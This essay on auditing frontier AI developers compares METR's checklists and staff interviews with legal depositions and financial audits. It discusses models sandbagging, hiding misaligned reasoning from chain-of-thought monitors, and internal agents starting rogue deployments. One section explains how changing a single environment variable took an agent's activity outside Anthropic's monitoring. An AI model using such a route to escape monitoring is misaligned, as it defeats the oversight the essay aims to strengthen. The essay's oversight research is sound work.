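The statements about reduced abilities, surprising features, deliberate underperformance and METR's access bear on whether Opus 4 was as unreliable as Anthropic claimed. The statements about hidden computation and training on its reasoning bear on whether the model could hide its plans.

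Some of the items are better drafted than others. On deliberate underperformance, METR asked Anthropic to confirm both that nobody had observed it and that the company had run monitoring that should have detected it, because a developer that never looked could truthfully report seeing nothing. Elsewhere METR asked only about what the company knew, such as whether there was any "known reason" for the chain of thought to look misleadingly innocuous. Before OpenAI discovered its accidental grading, it could have said in good faith that it knew of no such reason. METR partly addressed this problem by listing specific facts under the general statement, including the one about penalties for reasoning about deception.

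METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the completed checklist. An engineer who had worked on the relevant training run might then spot an error that the person filling in the form had missed. METR later checked some of the answers in a staff interview. It could not publish the answers, so outsiders can read only the ten statements.

### Making a question harder to evade

Suppose an auditor asks, "Was there significant training pressure on the model's chain of thought?" The company gets to decide what "significant" means. It also gets to decide what counts as training pressure, and its staff may think only of deliberate penalties. "The model" might leave out earlier models whose outputs helped to train the current one. And if the reply is "no", the auditor cannot tell whether anyone checked. A better version would be:

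> For each training stage of the released model, and of any earlier model whose outputs helped train it, state whether any score, penalty, filter or human rating depended on text in the chain of thought. Include cases where a grader received that text but was not instructed to judge it. For each case, give the dates, the share of training episodes affected and the grader's instructions. If you know of no such case, state who checked, which records they examined and which stages nobody has checked.

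Here the company supplies a number and the auditor decides whether it is negligible. The second sentence would catch accidental grading like OpenAI's. The last sentence makes it harder to answer "none", because the company has to describe a search or admit that it didn't do one. Under the federal limit this would probably count as a single question, since it all concerns one subject.

Precise questions also have drawbacks. Answering this one may require someone to check the settings of every training run, so auditors should save such questions for assumptions that the safety case depends on. A company can also answer a narrow question accurately without mentioning a closely related problem. METR's checklist guards against this with a catch-all item, in which the developer confirms that it has withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's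 autonomous abilities could be.

Poor wording can also undermine a company's questions to its own staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an internal survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

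An auditor could easily mistake a blank answer on a questionnaire for a confirmation. Recording "confirmed", "denied" and "not answered" separately would prevent this.

### Anthropic's "negligible" training pressure

During the 2025 review, METR followed up on five subjects, including how far training might have made Opus 4's chain of thought harder to monitor. METR reports that Anthropic had initially indicated in its checklist answers that training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible". Anthropic revised certain sections of the risk report as a result, and later published some information on the subject in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5.

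The answer mattered because it affected Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was not secretly deceptive. Anthropic reasoned that a deceptive model would very probably have shown some sign of its motives in all the reasoning and behaviour that people had monitored, unless it had devised a way to hide them without any written reasoning. But if training had discouraged the model from writing down misaligned thoughts, it might have left them out by habit, without any planning. METR kept this as a significant objection in its final review, noting that Anthropic had reported in its own checklist answers that there was training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning "to a limited extent".

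METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. The correction weakened one reason for that conclusion, but the others were sufficient. For a model capable of serious damage, the developer would have to rely much more on evidence about the model's goals, and the same correction might change the conclusion.

The first answer seems to have come from miscommunication inside Anthropic, and there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead METR. An oath would therefore have been little help, since people can sincerely swear to something false. The error came to light because METR asked for the details behind the answer and Anthropic then checked. This is good evidence for asking a second time, but it doesn't show whether written questions or conversations with staff work better, because METR says only that some replies to its follow-up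 requests came in writing and some in calls, not which kind this one was.

METR's other requests had mixed results. Anthropic shared evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. METR also asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in "effective compute" between models. Effective compute is an estimate of how much computing power a model's performance would have required with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic at first gave few details about its method, but provided more later. METR could not directly verify the estimates, even though they helped persuade it that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

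A company's answer can be slightly narrower than the auditor's question. METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning the risk report or anything it depended on, such as the Opus 4 system card. By METR's account, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. That answer would leave out an employee's complaint that the system card was misleading if the complaint did not allege a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though METR's question covered it. There may have been no such complaint, but to be sure, an auditor has to compare the answer with the question word by word and ask again.

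Both documents went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version contains 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR cautions that the two lists do not match item for item, because some issues in the final version are new and Anthropic dealt with some of the points in conversation or in other messages. Since the total fell by 11 despite the new issues, probably more than 11 of the original ones disappeared. But a company can remove an objection by supplying a missing fact or by toning down a sentence, and the totals do not show which happened. Better answers could not have removed every issue, because two of the three remaining significant ones concern what Opus 4 might have been doing without putting it into words, which Anthropic's staff could not know for sure either.

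Checklist answers also go out of date. An accurate answer about Opus 4 would have given auditors no information about the later accidents with Claude Mythos Preview, so they need to ask the question again for every model.

### One questionnaire for four developers

In early 2026 METR extended the method from one company's report to four companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. The assessment covered four weeks of each company's activities and was not tied to a particular model release.

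METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep operating on their own without human knowledge or approval. It looked at the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR could test for means by giving the models tasks. Opportunity depends on each company's safeguards, so there METR had to rely more heavily on what the companies told it. For Anthropic, it also had findings from a red-teaming exercise in which an outsider embedded in the company probed for weaknesses. Such findings are valuable because they can contradict a company's own description of its monitoring.

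The main weakness was that a company could refuse without the public learning of it. METR let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before the company approved non-public information for inclusion, so a developer could have dropped out because it disliked how its answers looked. When a client refuses to sign, a financial auditor has to give no opinion, which in effect discloses the refusal. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what developers should disclose.

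Sending the same questions to several companies lets the auditor compare their answers, which a single review does not allow. If three developers describe a particular safeguard in detail and the fourth replies with a sentence, the auditor knows to ask the fourth for more. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report could make few of these comparisons, because METR tried not to invite striking ones between the companies. A standing questionnaire also saves work, because the developer can update its earlier answers for the next model, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

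METR has since listed a second exercise, for August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* groups the questions for developers under alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Under alignment, METR now proposes to examine at every developer whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, which was the issue behind the answer Anthropic had to correct in 2025.

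### A survey with published answers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them a much weaker questionnaire. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about external testing before release, three about internal deployment, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies may skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient. The institute asks them not to include confidential information because it plans to publish every response in full. A panel of independent experts considers the answers when grading each company.

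These conditions rule out most of what an auditor needs. A company can hardly describe the faults in its training runs without revealing confidential information, and it can skip any question that would be embarrassing to answer honestly. The institute also invites companies to refer to public documents. When it asked which organisations had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and for which risks, Anthropic referred it to the company's system cards and transparency web pages. A litigant who answered this way would have to identify the relevant passages, though these documents are at least public and fairly easy to search.

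Because the survey answers are published, anyone who knows better can challenge them, an advantage METR's checklists lack. The institute also keeps the same questions between editions so that readers can see changes over time. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again has 34 questions, divided in the same way.

The institute asks companies which concerns their whistleblowing policies cover, and the options include misleading communications about AI capabilities to outsiders, including evaluators. An employee who notices a wrong answer in a completed checklist may need that protection before telling the auditor.

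## Questioning staff directly

An auditor can ask to interview the people who did the work instead of waiting for an employee to notice a wrong answer and report it. This is similar to a deposition in a lawsuit, but employees can usually decline an auditor's interview. In both cases, the value of the answers depends heavily on who gives them and who chose that person.

### How a deposition runs

Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs depositions. A litigant sends every other party written notice of the time, the place and the witness's name. No judge attends. A court reporter usually puts the witness under oath and takes down every word, and the testimony is often filmed. The lawyer who called the deposition asks questions, and the other side's lawyers can then cross-examine the witness much as they would at trial. By default, each side can take up to ten depositions of up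 to seven hours each, according to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 30*, so lawyers must choose their witnesses carefully.

No judge is present at a deposition, so an objection seldom stops the questioning. The objecting lawyer states it briefly, without hinting at an answer, and the witness answers anyway. The judge can decide later whether a jury may hear the answer. A lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to protect a privilege, to enforce a limit set by the court, or to ask the court to end or restrict the deposition.

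Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a deposition in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, excerpted on the forum LessWrong, shows how these rules apply in practice. Sutskever's lawyer objects to the form of many questions, but Sutskever generally answers them anyway. When Musk's lawyer asks who has copies of a memo, Sutskever's lawyer tells Sutskever not to reveal anything he learned from his lawyers. Near the end, Sutskever's lawyer warns that the witness will not stay beyond seven hours.

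A witness can ask to review the transcript and has 30 days to list any changes, with reasons. The transcript can also be useful in other lawsuits. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs the depositions of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, from the Musk case. One reason was that the plaintiffs could compare them with what the witnesses say later. An auditor could similarly compare interviews from one model's review with those from the next, but only if it keeps word-for-word records and the contract lets it reuse them.

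### The company's witness and the engineer

A litigant can depose a particular engineer, who speaks from personal knowledge, or use Rule 30(b)(6) to question the company itself on listed topics. The company's representatives must testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization", even if they did not work on the matter. Buchert and Vandiver write in *The Road to (Hopefully) Smoother Corporate Representative Depositions* that preparing these representatives may include reviewing documents, talking to past employees and reading earlier witnesses' testimony.

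Since December 2020 the two sides have had to confer in good faith about the topics. The committee that drafted this change had also wanted them to confer about who the witness would be. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2019) records that the committee dropped this requirement after very strong opposition. Many objectors said case law lets the organisation alone choose its witness.

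Suppose the topic is "the text that each grader received in each training run of the released model". The company's witness would have to ask every team that ran a grader, and probably have somebody check the configuration files. If the witness replied "I don't know", the litigant could complain to the judge that the company had not prepared properly. An engineer who built one of the graders could say "I don't know" about the other runs without having done anything wrong, but could describe that one grader in detail, including any doubts that never got into a report.

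The company's witness can answer questions on far more topics than an engineer can, but has learned much of this from colleagues and lawyers and may repeat their misunderstandings. An auditor might therefore use the witness to establish the official account and find out who did what, then question engineers to test that account.

The nearest counterpart in AI audits to the company's witness is probably a call in which the developer's staff answer an auditor's follow-up questions, as Anthropic's staff did for METR in 2025. An auditor could get closer to Rule 30(b)(6) by sending the topics in advance and asking the speaker to say at the start which colleagues and records they had consulted. Their answer would often show whether anyone had looked into the topics before the call.

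### Sworn testimony about a safety review at OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about a safety procedure at a frontier developer, although that was not its main subject. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The trial began in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026.

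Some of the testimony concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews new models before release. On 6 May the court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, which relied on a report by The Verge. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

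Sutskever's deposition, taken seven months earlier, appears to cover the same episode. In 2023 he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever how he knew. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the screenshots in that section all came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but that it was "secondhand knowledge", which he now regarded as "an invitation for further investigation".

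A few short questions established that Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him about the alleged lie. Without his answers, somebody who had only the memo and Murati's testimony might count him as a second witness. To determine whether the allegation is true, an investigator would need Kwon's own account, Altman's reply and the safety board's records.

Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Witnesses under oath can still be biased, so anyone weighing their testimony has to allow for interests like these.

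Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, Axios reports. An auditor would care more about whether the model had missed its safety review and what the review would have found. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the safety review was right.

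These depositions also came late. Sutskever was testifying about events nearly two years earlier, and he often said he did not remember. Staff who talk to an auditor a few weeks after a training run are not under oath, but they should remember much more.

### METR's interviews at Anthropic

METR tried voluntary staff questioning in 2025, while reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. After reading Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It also let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately and arrange structured one-to-one interviews.

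Each part of this design addresses a different problem. An employee who has read the official answer knows which reply would contradict it, and may defer to whoever wrote it. Private contact makes it harder for managers to learn who is talking to METR. In a one-to-one interview, no colleague can correct or discourage the speaker. Asking everyone the same questions lets the auditor compare their replies with one another as well as with the checklist.

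METR's earlier request that Anthropic show employees the completed checklist conflicts with the interviews, because anyone who reads the answers can no longer give an independent account. An auditor could avoid this by interviewing employees first and asking the company to circulate the answers afterwards.

The questions have to be open-ended for the same reason. For example, an interviewer might ask, "In the runs you worked on, what did the graders get to see?" If the engineer says the graders saw only final answers, the interviewer can ask how the engineer knows and who would know better. The interviewer should read out the company's own answer only at the end, if at all.

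METR published its review on 28 October, about ten weeks after Anthropic sent it the draft report. By then METR had managed to interview only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between the checklist and what this person believed.

This is weak evidence, because one person is unlikely to have known about everything on a checklist that ranged from hidden computation to deliberate underperformance in tests. The employee's agreement would also prove little if they and the checklist's author shared a mistaken belief. Anthropic corrected its answer on training pressure during the review, and METR does not say whether the interview came before or after the correction. If it came before, the interview failed to reveal the error.

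### Comprehension audits

Staff may know less about their own work than an auditor expects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, so an engineer may be responsible for a training pipeline without having read much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test for this by having the people responsible for a piece of research explain it without help from AI.

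They support the proposal with a study of public code from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had left in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. The trend is consistent with people paying less attention to each line, but it does not prove that reviewers understand less, and frontier developers may work differently from open-source projects.

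The auditors would first choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would study its code and records without telling the people who produced it, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. The organisation responsible would propose who attends, and the auditors would check the names against the history of the work. They could summon others who had played a material part and ignore proposed attendees who had not. The organisation would therefore have less control over who speaks than it does under Rule 30(b)(6). If the meeting did not take place by the deadline, the contribution would go on hold as if it had failed.

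The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a doctoral oral exam. Contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it as they did and how it can go wrong. They could use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They would have to say when an answer relied on something they had learned after finishing the work. The auditors would ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check their understanding, and depart from their agenda if an answer seemed rehearsed.

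Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tests training configurations and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team lead says the software would leave it out of the ranking, and the auditor asks to see the code that does this. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though it had explained the overall design well.

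The team lead is sincere but wrong, as an OpenAI employee might have been about graders and the chain of thought. An interviewer checking only the lead's honesty would have missed the mistake. The case is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often real auditors would catch such an error, but "show me where" is a good question for any staff interview.

Under the proposal, contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and know the findings and the analysis of results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands. No single person has to know everything, but at least one person present must be able to answer adequately on each important aspect.

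A team that meets this standard passes. If a team has a gap in a less important area, or one caused by a colleague's departure, it can receive a conditional pass with a deadline for closing the gap. A team with a serious gap in an important area fails, and the developer must then stop the release of any system that depends on the team's work, including for internal use, until the auditors verify that the problem is fixed. The team can appeal to a review board. The proposal rules out disciplinary action against individuals, since people who fear retaliation have a reason to bluff.

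In the other invented case, an engineer tested a model twice because the first run showed a six-point swing on one benchmark. The engineer reported the second run, but admits that they don't know what caused the swing and can't justify excluding the first result. The engineer passes because they understand what was done and what remains unresolved. For someone auditing a safety case, however, the same admission would be a reason to distrust the reported score, since a team can understand its evidence well even when that evidence is weak.

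No frontier developer has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, and their grades should agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the auditors could not tell when they didn't. One way to find out would be to include a few people who had agreed to be examined on work they had not done, and see whether the auditors gave them lower grades.

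### How many people to question

The same calculation that produced the figure of 22 audits can show how many staff to interview. Suppose that 20% of staff know of an error in the safety case and half of those would mention it in an interview. An interview with a randomly chosen employee then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of revealing the error and a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of *n* interviews reveals it is

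> 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)^n

This comes to 65% for ten interviews and 90% for 22. For comprehension audits, the 10% becomes the share of contributions that would fail. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Staff who know of the error | Of those, share who would say so | Chance that one interview reveals it | Chance that ten reveal it | Interviews needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
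| 50% | 50% | 25% | 94% | 9 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 22% | 91 |

Making staff more willing to talk can greatly reduce the number of interviews an auditor needs. If everyone who knew of the error would say so, the auditor would need 11 interviews instead of 22.

The calculation also shows that a single clean interview should reassure an auditor only slightly. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 30% chance of an error that 20% of staff know about. One random interview that turns up nothing should lower that estimate only to about 28%, and 22 such interviews should lower it to about 4%. On these assumptions, METR's one interview at Anthropic would hardly have changed an auditor's estimate, even if METR had chosen the employee at random.

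The auditor's chance of learning about an error depends heavily on which group they draw names from. Suppose six people know of the error and three of them would say so. If all six work in a team of 30, interviewing 16 of the team gives the auditor a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the three. This is fewer than 22 because each unsuccessful interview leaves a noticeably smaller group to draw from. But if the auditor draws 22 names from a company of 3,000, the chance is only about 2%. The auditor therefore needs to know which team did the work before drawing names.

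Volunteers are not a random sample of staff. Employees who know of an error may keep quiet because they fear the consequences, or may be especially keen to talk. If they are half as likely to volunteer as their colleagues, they make up about 11% of the volunteers instead of 20%, and the auditor needs 41 interviews instead of 22. If they are more likely to volunteer, the auditor needs fewer than 22. The auditor can't tell from the interviews which is the case, so if no interviewee reports an error, it can't reliably calculate how strong that evidence is.

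Witnesses chosen by the company can be less informative. If the company leaves out everyone who knows of an error, the auditor has no chance of hearing about it, however many people they interview. This can happen without bad faith. A manager looking for the best person to explain a training run may pick someone senior and articulate who knows the official account thoroughly but has not looked at the logs.

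The formula also assumes that the interviews are independent. Ten engineers who attended the same briefing may all leave out the same thing, so the auditor may learn little more from ten interviews than from one. If nobody knows of the error, even a perfect random sample will miss it. This seems to have been true of OpenAI's accidental grading before its automated check.

An auditor can get closer to a random sample by using the developer's code histories and access logs to list the people who worked on a training run, then drawing names from that list and contacting those people privately. METR had part of this arrangement in 2025, when it could approach employees who had not volunteered. The auditor should also pick some people deliberately, such as whoever configured the graders, because a random draw may miss the one person who can answer a particular question. It should count those interviews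 separately. It should also report how many of the randomly chosen people declined, because if half of them refuse, the rest are in effect volunteers.

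## What direct questioning adds to written material

Twenty interviews take up a lot of researchers' time, so they should give an auditor information that documents and written answers would not. An interview differs from a company questionnaire in three ways: an individual answers instead of the company, the answers are spoken instead of written, and the questioner can react to them. An auditor can often get one of these benefits without the others, for example by privately sending a written question to a single engineer.

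### The argument for access to staff

Charnock and colleagues argue in detail for letting outside evaluators question a developer's staff and watch them work. They say the people who build and run safety systems know things about them that nobody has written down, including where the gaps are. An evaluator who talks to these people can compare their experience with the company's formal account, which makes it harder for the company to withhold something important. The evaluator can also ask about surprises as they come up. Staff can demonstrate how a system works, which helps the evaluator design better tests. Evaluators who sit in on meetings can see how people decide to deploy a model or escalate an incident, and whether they follow the written procedure.

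Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may accidentally reveal trade secrets or concerns they have not raised with management. Staff may also censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see. The paper recommends combining interviews with documents and direct access to systems, because no single source is likely to be enough.

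Little of this argument rests on evidence from AI developers. The only such evidence in Charnock and colleagues' passage on access to staff is METR's questionnaire to four companies, which is a written method. Elsewhere, they mention that METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI how it had put together the datasets the two groups were analysing, and they quote one Anthropic employee whom METR interviewed. The most striking discovery from METR's pilot at Anthropic was a way to evade the company's monitoring, which Charnock and colleagues credit to direct access to its systems. The case for interviews therefore rests mostly on plausible reasoning about how organisations work, which few people have had the chance to test at a frontier developer.

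### Following up an answer

The flaw in Anthropic's monitoring is a good example of what follow-up questions could do. The monitors covered an internal agent's activity only if the software labelled it as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, removed the label, so the monitors no longer covered the activity. METR's evaluator found this and other flaws during three weeks of attacking parts of the monitoring system.

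An interviewer might have found the flaw by talking to an engineer. The interviewer would ask which agents the monitors cover, and the engineer would say those running in Claude Code. The interviewer would then ask how the software recognises Claude Code, and after the engineer mentioned the variable, ask whether an agent could change it. An outsider could hardly have included that last question in a written list, because it depends on the previous answer. In writing, the exchange would take three rounds, each perhaps several days long. But the interviewer would need to know enough about software to see why the variable mattered. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

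Rule 31 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a litigant depose a witness on written questions, a rarely used method that shows what a deposition loses without follow-up. The litigant sends the questions to the other parties, who have 14 days to add cross-questions. Each side then has seven more days to add questions in response to the other's. An officer reads the full list to the witness, who answers aloud and under oath. The officer records the answers but may not ask anything else.

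| Procedure | Who answers | Under oath? | Can the questioner react at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogatories | A party to the case, in writing, usually with a lawyer's help | Yes | No |
| Deposition on written questions | A witness, aloud | Yes | No |
| Oral deposition | A witness, aloud | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor's questionnaire | The company, in writing | No | No |
| Staff interview | An employee, aloud | No | Yes |

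A deposition by written questions under Rule 31 can be cheaper than an oral deposition because the lawyers need not attend. Lawyers can also use it to question witnesses who are not parties to the case, which interrogatories do not allow. Yet they mostly use it for routine matters, such as getting a records clerk to confirm that documents are authentic. If an answer is vague or surprising, the lawyer learns of it only after the deposition has ended. Lawyers prefer oral depositions in contested matters, which suggests that they place a high value on asking follow-up questions, although they may also want to see how a witness would come across to a jury.

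Auditors can follow up in writing as well as in conversation. Anthropic corrected its answer on training pressure after METR asked for details, and asking by letter might have worked equally well. But extra questions take less effort in conversation, so an auditor is likely to ask more of them. Conversation may also discourage people from stretching the truth. *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* reports a survey in which financial auditors' clients expected an auditor to challenge an aggressive answer more quickly in person than by e-mail. In practice, auditors may not be as quick as clients expect.

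### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A safety document may list a dozen safeguards without showing which ones the staff rely on. One Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the "[m]ain way we've defended against reward hacks". Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. An auditor who hears this has reason to examine how Anthropic strengthens its environments before spending time on other defences, but would still need evidence that the strengthening works.

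Financial auditors learn about undocumented practice through a standard technique called a walkthrough. The auditor follows one transaction from its beginning to its entry in the accounts, using the same records and software as the staff, and asks people what they do at each step. Someone auditing an AI developer could do the same with a suspicious transcript, following it from the monitor's alert to the person who decided what to do about it. If the written policy requires a review within a day but the reviewer opens a queue with three weeks of unread alerts, the auditor has found a delay that neither the policy nor a general question about it would have revealed.

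Questions can also lead to new documents. The best example from an AI developer is the investigation at OpenAI, where investigators asked how the company had chosen its transcripts and learned what kind they lacked. They already knew that transcripts existed, so they did not quite discover an unknown record. Charnock and colleagues say that being on site makes such questions easier to ask, particularly when the information is sensitive, but that people working off site can ask them too.

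*The Inquiry*, part of the report of the UK's official inquiry into the Iraq war, says that the inquiry relied heavily on official documents to choose questions for witnesses and write its account, but recognised the limits of the documentary record. To learn about the experiences of junior civilian staff who had served in Iraq, it held group meetings, which 48 people attended, and followed up a number of their points without attribution. Junior staff at an AI developer may likewise know how a safeguard works in daily use but seldom write the documents that describe it.

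### Answers without time to polish

Witnesses might answer more frankly in a live interview than in writing, because they have to choose their words without a lawyer's help. The closest experimental evidence comes from financial auditing, where researchers have compared e-mail with other ways of asking clients for information.

In *The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone*, Saiewitz (2014) asked 183 business professionals with an average of 11.6 years' experience to play a manager at a manufacturing company. Each participant could read 18 facts about one of the company's products. Nine suggested that its unsold stock had lost value, and nine suggested that it had not. The company wanted to report as much profit as possible, so it preferred not to write down the stock. A junior auditor then asked about the problem in an e-mail, an audio recording or a video, and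 the participants typed their replies.

Saiewitz scored each reply by counting the facts that went against the company's position and subtracting those that supported it. The average score was −0.45 after an e-mail, 0.14 after a video and 0.52 after an audio recording, so replies to e-mails were the most favourable to the company. The difference of nearly one fact between e-mail and audio is noticeable because the average reply mentioned only about four facts.

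However, the way the auditor asked explained only about 3.5% of the variation in the scores. The difference between e-mail and video is also less certain than Saiewitz's result suggests. He used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.038. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Saiewitz suggests two reasons for the effect. Hearing or seeing another person may take up some of the attention people need to defend a position, and people may cooperate more when they are aware of dealing with a human. Video did no better than audio, so an auditor who cannot visit might do just as well by phone.

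The wording of the request also mattered. Saiewitz gave some participants a professionally worded question and others a clumsy, casual version. Among people who received an e-mail, the average score was −0.78 for the casual version and −0.07 for the professional one, so replies to the professional e-mail were nearly balanced. Saiewitz and Kida (2017) later published a journal article on the experiment under the same title.

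The experiment is weaker evidence for interviews than it first appears, because nobody gave a spoken answer or faced a follow-up question, and no lawyer helped with the e-mail replies. It tested the effect of how the auditor delivers a question, but an auditor of an AI developer would also want to know how the answer changes when the employee has to speak. The survey in *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* is more direct evidence. Clients said that e-mail let them word their answers more carefully to support the company's preferred position. This fits the theory, but clients may misjudge how much they adjust their answers.

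Live questioning can also make auditors less willing to ask for information. In an experiment published in 2013, Bennett and Hatfield had graduate auditing students play new auditors while stand-ins played their clients. According to Saiewitz, the students were more willing to request additional information by e-mail than face to face, apparently because they wanted to avoid an uncomfortable conversation with a senior client. However, *The Role of Communication Mode in Auditor-Client Interactions* (2020) found that most of the junior auditors it surveyed preferred to talk to clients face to face, although they used e-mail about as often. Still, a young evaluator interviewing a famous AI researcher might feel the same reluctance as the students and leave some questions unasked, which is worse than getting polished answers to them.

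Auditors may also be easier to persuade in person. Saiewitz describes an experiment by Nöteberg and Hunton in which auditors who received a client's explanation for a problem once were more likely to accept it if it came by e-mail, but after repeated explanations they were more likely to accept it face to face. An evaluator who spends months in a developer's office will hear the company's explanations many times.

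### Separate accounts and private doubts

Two engineers who accurately remember the same training run will give accounts that agree. People who want to mislead an auditor have to agree on a story, and they may not have prepared for a question about an unimportant detail. An auditor who questions people separately can therefore learn from whether their answers match, even without knowing who is right. Mira Murati did this at OpenAI when she checked Sam Altman's account of the legal advice with the general counsel.

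Two engineers may disagree without either of them lying, for example because one is describing an early training run and the other a late one. The auditor then has a specific question to settle with the logs. Agreement is harder to interpret if the engineers attended the same briefing.

A company's written answer can also hide how sure its staff are. If five engineers were asked separately how confident they are that a monitor covered every agent, four might say 99%, 99%, 95% and 90%, and the fifth 40%. The average is about 85%, which the company might reasonably summarise as "we are fairly confident". An auditor would learn much more by asking the fifth engineer what prompted the doubt. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 likewise left out that five staff had changed their survey answers.

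Charnock and colleagues propose asking technical staff whether current alignment methods will remain reliable for the next three, six and twelve months. If they expect a method to fail, the evaluator would ask whether a replacement is likely to be ready in time. Such forecasts may be badly calibrated, but a wide spread of answers would at least show that the company has no settled view.

An auditor can get much of this information without a live interview. For example, the auditor could send each engineer the same short written question and promise not to show the answers to managers. Some people will reveal a doubt more readily on a private form than in person to a stranger. An interview is most useful afterwards, to find out why one person's answer differs from the rest.

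### The Nimrod safety case

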